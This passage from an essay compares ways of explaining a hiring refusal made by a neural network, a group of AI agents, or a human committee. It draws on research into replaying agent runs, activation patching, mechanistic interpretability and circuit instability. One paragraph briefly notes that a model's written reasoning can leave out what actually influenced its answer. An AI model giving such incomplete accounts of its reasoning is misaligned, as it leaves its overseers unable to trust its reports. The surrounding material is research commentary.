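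The songs and starting counts were the same in every world, but the people were different, so the experiment resembles resampling a model's chain of reasoning rather than replaying it exactly. Both show the range of outcomes that can follow from one starting point. If a song comes first in one world and 40th in another, its quality can't fully explain why it came first. A company could learn something similar by giving the same application to eight committees. If four of them offered an interview, the applicant's CV would only partly explain her rejection.

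In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) let a market develop and then reversed the popularity ranking that new visitors saw, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered. The experiment changed a group's internal state partway through its history while leaving the songs and the website as they were, which makes it the closest of these studies to activation patching. This was possible because the relevant part of the group's memory was a set of numbers on a website, whereas most of what a hiring committee knows isn't stored where anyone can edit it.

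### Groups of AI agents

Suppose the company replaces the committee with four AI agents that discuss each application and vote. They divide the work and influence each other as human members do, but the company can save the whole discussion, copy it and restart it from any message.

Research on why such groups fail began with reading their logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) had language models read the logs of failed tasks and name the responsible agent and the decisive step. The models were better at finding the agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they read it bit by bit. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. A committee's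 minutes have the same limitation as evidence of what caused a failure.

*DoVer* (2025) tests such explanations on groups of agents that search the web or solve mathematics problems. It turns each explanation into a correction, such as a changed message or plan, and resumes the run from the corrected step. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), DoVer accepts a correction if it succeeds in two out of three replays. A benchmark called *Who&When Pro* instead inserts a single error into a successful run and replays it, so the researchers know which step was decisive.

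A correction followed by a success can still mislead, because the agents might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by adding a placebo. They tested single agents doing office work for a simulated online shop, but the same procedure would work for a group:

1. Restore the state just before step $t$ of a failed run.
2. Replace the agent's action $a_t$ with a corrected action $a'$.
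3. Let the same agent continue on its own five times, and count the successes.
4. Do the same again with the original action $a_t$ in place.

If $m'$ of the five continuations succeed with the corrected action and $m$ of the five succeed with the original one, the score is

$$\frac{m' - m}{5}.$$

The company could use this on the applicant's refusal by counting an interview as a success. Suppose the third agent wrote that her two-year gap made her unreliable. The engineers replace that message with one saying she spent the gap caring for a parent, and four of five continuations end in an interview, compared with one of five with the original message. The score is $(4 - 1)/5 = 0.6$, so the change raised her chance of an interview by an estimated 60 percentage points. Five continuations give only a rough estimate, but the engineers can run more.

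Canale and Soulis took 62 failures that simply restarting almost never fixed and asked 13 models to find a correction for each. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 points, though its lead over the others was too small to be reliable, and no model could repair five of the failures. When the researchers made a strong model intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points. On older benchmarks, which compare a diagnosis with a label, always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time. A method can therefore match the labels without finding a step where a change would have helped.

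Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful correction needn't identify the original cause. Even if a fourth agent could have rescued the application by rereading the CV, its failure to do so didn't necessarily turn the others against the applicant. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for the smallest change that turns a failure into a success. It found one for 42.7% of failed runs, though it confirmed some by predicting the outcome instead of rerunning. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent generate a step again instead of correcting it, and measures how the outcomes shift. It also estimates how steps interact, which matters when two agents would each have vetoed the applicant. So far, it has been validated only on artificial cases with known causes.

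Engineers can also change what agents remember, or who they think is speaking. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that moved a wrong claim, word for word, from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user or a tool. The rate at which the model explicitly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. In another experiment, agents played a repeated game in which they could cooperate or exploit each other. Replacing most of the game's history with invented cooperative rounds raised cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4% for one model, and by less for weaker models. An investigator can't make a human committee remember cooperation that never happened, or hear the chair's objection as if the newest member had raised it.

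### What each experiment holds fixed

The table sets these studies beside experiments on a network's internal parts.

| Experiment | What changes | What stays the same | What the result describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation | One component's activation | The input and the equations for all other components | One decision, or an average over many |
| Activation patching | One activation, replaced by its value on another input | The input and the equations for all other components | One decision, or an average over many |
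| Fictitious applications | The name and other details on the application | The job; random assignment balances the rest | Averages for a company or for all companies |
| Indian management trial | Up to 38 practices at once | Nothing within a plant; random assignment balances the groups | An average over plants |
| Worker deaths | One worker is gone | Nothing within a firm; matched firms show the usual trend | An average over firms |
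| Chief executives in hospital | The leader is absent for a time | Who leads the company | An average over companies |
| Music market | Who visits, and in the follow-up the displayed counts | The songs and the website | The range of outcomes from one start |
| AI agents, one step corrected | One message or action | The models and everything before that step, if the restoration is exact | One failure, as a change in its chance of success |

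Premise 5 is false as it stands, since researchers can change what an organization receives, how it works and who is present. But experiments on human organizations usually rely on other differences evening out over many cases, whereas an engineer can hold the rest of a neural network fixed within a single case. A more defensible version of the premise is that nobody can change one part of a particular human decision, keep the rest the same and see what results.

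The last row shows that engineers can experiment on a single decision by a committee of AI agents, so the problem isn't simply that a group made the decision. They can't do this with a human committee because nobody can save and restore the people on it.

### When the copies agree with each other but not with the original

Restoring a group of agents is harder than loading a file. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each one five times. To keep the test simple, they used a fixed script instead of a language model to choose the actions. The five copies of a state agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

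The saved files did not record how far the original run had got through its list of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, all 24 states replayed correctly. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the error. The final score never changed in this test, and nobody has measured whether such mismatches affect what real agents do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how often a restored run matches the original. They found no such figure for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

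Editing an agent's memory can create a situation that no real sequence of events would have produced. Suppose an agent misread an applicant's dates and the group has already emailed her a refusal. If the engineers correct the agent's memory but leave the email in the outbox, the agents will have a record that she qualifies and another that they rejected her. To measure the mistake's full effect, the engineers have to restart from before it happened or change the memory and the outbox together.

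Many systems also don't save the states needed for a restart. DoVer depends on saved checkpoints, and adding them to existing systems took considerable engineering work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents. Its final analysis relies mainly on records of messages and transcripts, and the investigators could not query the main model involved. METR had already called for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

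## From a measured effect to an explanation

According to Premise 6, anyone who knows what each part did can explain the decision. Suppose the engineers have overcome the difficulties with Premise 4. They patch one attention head, stop later components from compensating, and see the logit difference in favour of "no" fall from 2.0 to 0.5. They have found a place in the network that the refusal depends on. Researchers call this localization.

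The engineers still don't know what the head computes. It might detect employment gaps, subtract one date from another, or respond to any line that breaks the pattern of the lines above it. Any of these would make the head matter for a CV with a two-year gap. Even if further experiments showed that the head subtracts dates, they still couldn't predict which of next week's applicants the model will refuse, because that depends on what the later layers do with the result.

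In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that people need this last kind of knowledge before they can rely on a system in new situations. Their example is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. If somebody sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label shows where the answer came from, but not why CLIP classifies by the label rather than the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows this can predict how a label will affect CLIP's classification of a picture they have never tested.

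*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two tests of whether an explanation is usable in this sense. In forward simulation, someone gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the original input, output and explanation, and predict what the model will do when the input changes. The applicant could take the second test herself by predicting whether the model would have interviewed her if the gap had been six months, but a table of attention heads would hardly help her do that.

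A model's own account might help more, even if it is wrong about the mechanism. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that a model's written reasoning is a much better basis for such predictions than a list of influential features. But written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, as the experiments with hints in the prompt showed.

### The microprocessor

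Jonas and Kording (2017) ran the best-known test of whether knowing the effect of every part of a system amounts to understanding it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I. Another team had already worked out from microscope photographs how the chip's 3,510 transistors connect, so a simulator could reproduce the state of every transistor and wire identically on every run.

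The researchers used three games as the chip's "behaviours": *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
| --- | --- |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) A researcher might conclude that some of the 186 are "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Jonas and Kording call this grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game. Suppose one of them helps to carry the 1 when the chip adds two numbers, and only *Donkey Kong* needs that carry before it shows its first picture. Disabling that transistor would stop only *Donkey Kong*, even though the transistor is used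 for arithmetic in general. Testing a fourth game would probably show that the label is wrong.

Other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, though none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in producing it. A statistical method for inferring how regions of the chip influence one another identified some connections correctly but missed an obvious one. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six signals revealed the chip's clock, but not how the chip processes information.

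An electrical engineering student can give the explanation that these methods missed. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add two stored numbers, and decodes it. Its arithmetic unit then adds the numbers using adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas describes an "incredibly vast" gulf between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and understanding how that transistor helps the chip compute.

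The study shows that the phrase "what the part did" is ambiguous in the six-premise argument. It can mean the difference the part made to the result, or the job the part performed. Premise 4 uses the first meaning, but Premise 6 is plausible only with the second. Someone who knew every transistor's job and how the jobs fit together could explain the chip, but no list of which games stop working contains that information.

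### Better hypotheses

One could reply that the researchers had all the access they wanted but lacked good hypotheses, and Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that better theories would have been the most obvious help, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They would also have liked to control the code the chip was running. If it had done the same sum at every step, disabling a transistor would have been much more informative than it was while a whole game was loading. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* similarly argues that answers about the brain come from precise hypotheses and carefully designed tasks, and that neural data alone won't provide them.

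Someone looking for an adder could feed the chip pairs of numbers, find a group of transistors whose output always equals the sum, replace that output with the sum of a different pair, and see whether the program continues as if it had added that pair. Activation patching on matched inputs already resembles this test, so the chip study is a weaker objection to recent work on networks than to zeroing out neurons one by one. For the circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses between two names, there is a description of what each group of attention heads does, and that description led to a correct prediction about when the model would make mistakes.

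That success involved one type of sentence in a small model from 2019. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 small and explaining reasoning or planning in the largest systems. Part of the reason is that nobody can supply the equivalent of "processors contain adders" for a neural network. A small team designed the 6502 and named its modules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Sparse autoencoders can suggest candidate features, but somebody still has to work out what they are for.

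Knowing a mechanism does help to predict new cases when the hypothesis about it is good. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when a language model would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two others. Earlier researchers had proposed that the model compares the price with each limit and combines the results, and had found where it stores those results. Huang and colleagues made the questions unfamiliar with changes that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign.

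Their best method works like this:

1. Run the model on the unfamiliar question and save the activations that should hold the intermediate result.
2. Insert them into runs on ordinary questions that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Check how strongly those runs now favour the answer the model gave to the unfamiliar question.

If they favour it strongly, the model is probably still using its usual mechanism, so its answer is probably right. The researchers scored each method by how reliably it ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and theirs improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. This is good evidence that mechanisms can support prediction. But the researchers started with hypotheses that others had already tested, and the predictions came from a procedure rather than from a person who had understood an explanation. The method also predicts whether an answer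 will be correct, and most hiring decisions have no known correct answer.

### How many explanations fit

Rival hypotheses may pass all the same tests. Suppose a tiny network flags an application for a second look when exactly one of two referees recommends the applicant. The network has two hidden units. Its output is three times the first unit's value minus twice the second's, and it flags the application when that output is positive.

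| Referees who recommend her | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

An engineer could say that Unit 1 detects "at least one" (any value above 0), Unit 2 detects "both" (only its highest value), and the network raises the flag for "at least one, but not both". Another engineer could swap the two labels, and both accounts would fit every row.

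An intervention can test the second engineer's claim that Unit 1 detects "both". In the case with one recommendation, we change Unit 1 from 1 to 0, its value when neither referee recommends her. If the claim is right, this should change nothing, since 0 and 1 both count as "not both". But the output falls to −2 and the flag disappears, so the second engineer is wrong.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that such tests don't always leave a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the same task, known as XOR. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that did the task perfectly by themselves. When they labelled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates, an average of about 536 labellings per circuit fitted the activations, giving 45,543 explanations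 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as its steps should. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. In their network, the intervention that ruled out the second engineer's explanation would therefore have left many candidates.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though the reduction stopped being significant after four tasks. Selecting for simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one either.

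These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

The lack of a unique explanation may not matter to someone who only wants predictions, a position Méloux and colleagues take seriously. If two accounts predict the same decision for every possible CV, the applicant can use either to work out how to get an interview. It matters more if she wants to know whether the model classed her as unreliable in reaching its decision, because accounts that make the same predictions could still differ on that.

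### Whether the circuit stays the same

Researchers working on language models can't list every possible circuit, so they measure the effect of each connection on a sample of inputs, average the results and keep the strongest connections. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the sample and the method. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks: choosing between two names, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a phrase with a later year.

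They compared circuits by their overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

Two circuits of 20 connections each, with 14 in common, have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54. The results in the table are averages over models and tasks. The error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

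| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new random draw from the same examples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 random draws. The average in the first row is well below 0.8.

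The choice of method mattered even more. On the task with years, two settings of one popular method gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the same Llama model. The reported overlap of 0.086 implies that they shared only three connections, yet each matched the full model on about 80% of inputs. The lowest overlap, 0.071, came from the task with names, but the circuits there got about 70% of the answers wrong, so the low overlap may reflect a failed search more than rival explanations.

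The study may overstate the instability. It mainly tested one family of fast approximations, and it counted all connections equally, so changes in minor connections could hide a stable core. Instability also doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good, because some of it may be noise that better methods could remove.

But some of the variation is in the network itself. When the researchers measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a typical connection's effect still varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about half its average. Engineers can still calculate a connection's exact effect on the applicant's own refusal, compared with one chosen alternative, but that effect may differ for another applicant. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching doesn't support claims about inputs outside the range the experimenter chose. The most exact results are therefore the hardest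 to use in an explanation that predicts new cases.

### Named parts and stated reasons

Explanations are easier to think of for organizations than for neural networks. An investigator who has never met the hiring committee or read its files can suggest several. Perhaps the budget holder thought the applicant would cost too much, the technical expert doubted her skills, or the chair follows an unwritten rule about gaps. These hypotheses come easily because the members have titles and duties and discuss applications in a language the investigator speaks. Kästner and Crook point out that the parts of a trained network, by contrast, take on specialized roles that programmers usually don't anticipate, and that those parts may not be neurons or layers.

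The explanations are also short and in a form people can use. If the applicant is told "They don't like gaps of more than a year," she can guess how the committee would treat a gap of six months without knowing anything about the members' brains.

But a job title describes what somebody is supposed to do, and the budget holder may have spoken only about the applicant's personality. People's stated reasons can also be wrong, even when sincere. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess male and female applicants for jobs such as police chief. The assessors tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths an applicant of the preferred sex had. Assessors who turned down a woman could honestly say that she lacked the most important qualification, without noticing that they considered it the most important because a man had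 it. When assessors committed to criteria before learning an applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

That experiment could expose the false reasons because it compared many assessors. If all four committee members say that the applicant lacked experience, the investigator can look for documents that contradict them. But documents may not be enough to settle which account is right, as the long dispute over the *Challenger* launch shows. With a language model, engineers can test the stated reason by changing the applicant's experience and rerunning the decision.

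Labels for the parts of a network can mislead in the same way. The key challenges listed in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) include distinguishing accurate explanations from stories that people impose on a network. The label "backup" didn't fit several of the GPT-2 heads it was given to, but other researchers could test and correct it. Hypotheses are easier to test on networks, and testing makes them more useful, but researchers need to come up with them first, and organizations are a better source of them.

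### Who can run the experiments

So far, "engineers" has meant people who have the weights, the logs and permission to use both. Millière and Buckner note that even the size and training data of proprietary models such as GPT-4 aren't public. Both circuit studies above used either networks the researchers had trained or models whose weights anyone can download. The company that makes Claude carried out the swaps of "spider" for "ant" in it.

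What people can do about the refusal depends on their position.

| Who is asking | With the model | With the committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company that runs the model itself | Replay the decision, edit the CV, patch activations | Question the members and read every document |
| A company that rents the model | Edit the CV and ask again, while the vendor still offers the same version | The same |
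| The applicant | Ask for a reason, or apply again | Ask for a reason, or apply again |

When a company rents the model, the vendor has the weights and the company has the application. Unless the two cooperate, nobody can patch the activations behind the refusal, even if both have kept good records.

Being able to send the model new inputs is still useful. Kästner and Crook describe methods that estimate which features of an input mattered for a decision, or which changes would have reversed it. Some of these methods need only the model's answers. A regulator could send the model a thousand slightly different versions of the applicant's CV. This would show which parts of her application the refusal depended on, but not how the model arrived at it.

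The applicant usually can't do even that. She has one refusal letter, and it makes little difference to her whether a model or a committee made the decision. The committee may be easier for her to approach, because one of its members might tell her what happened, and a court can order the company to hand over its emails. A court could also order a vendor to open its model to an expert, but the expert would still need complete records and a good idea of what to look for.
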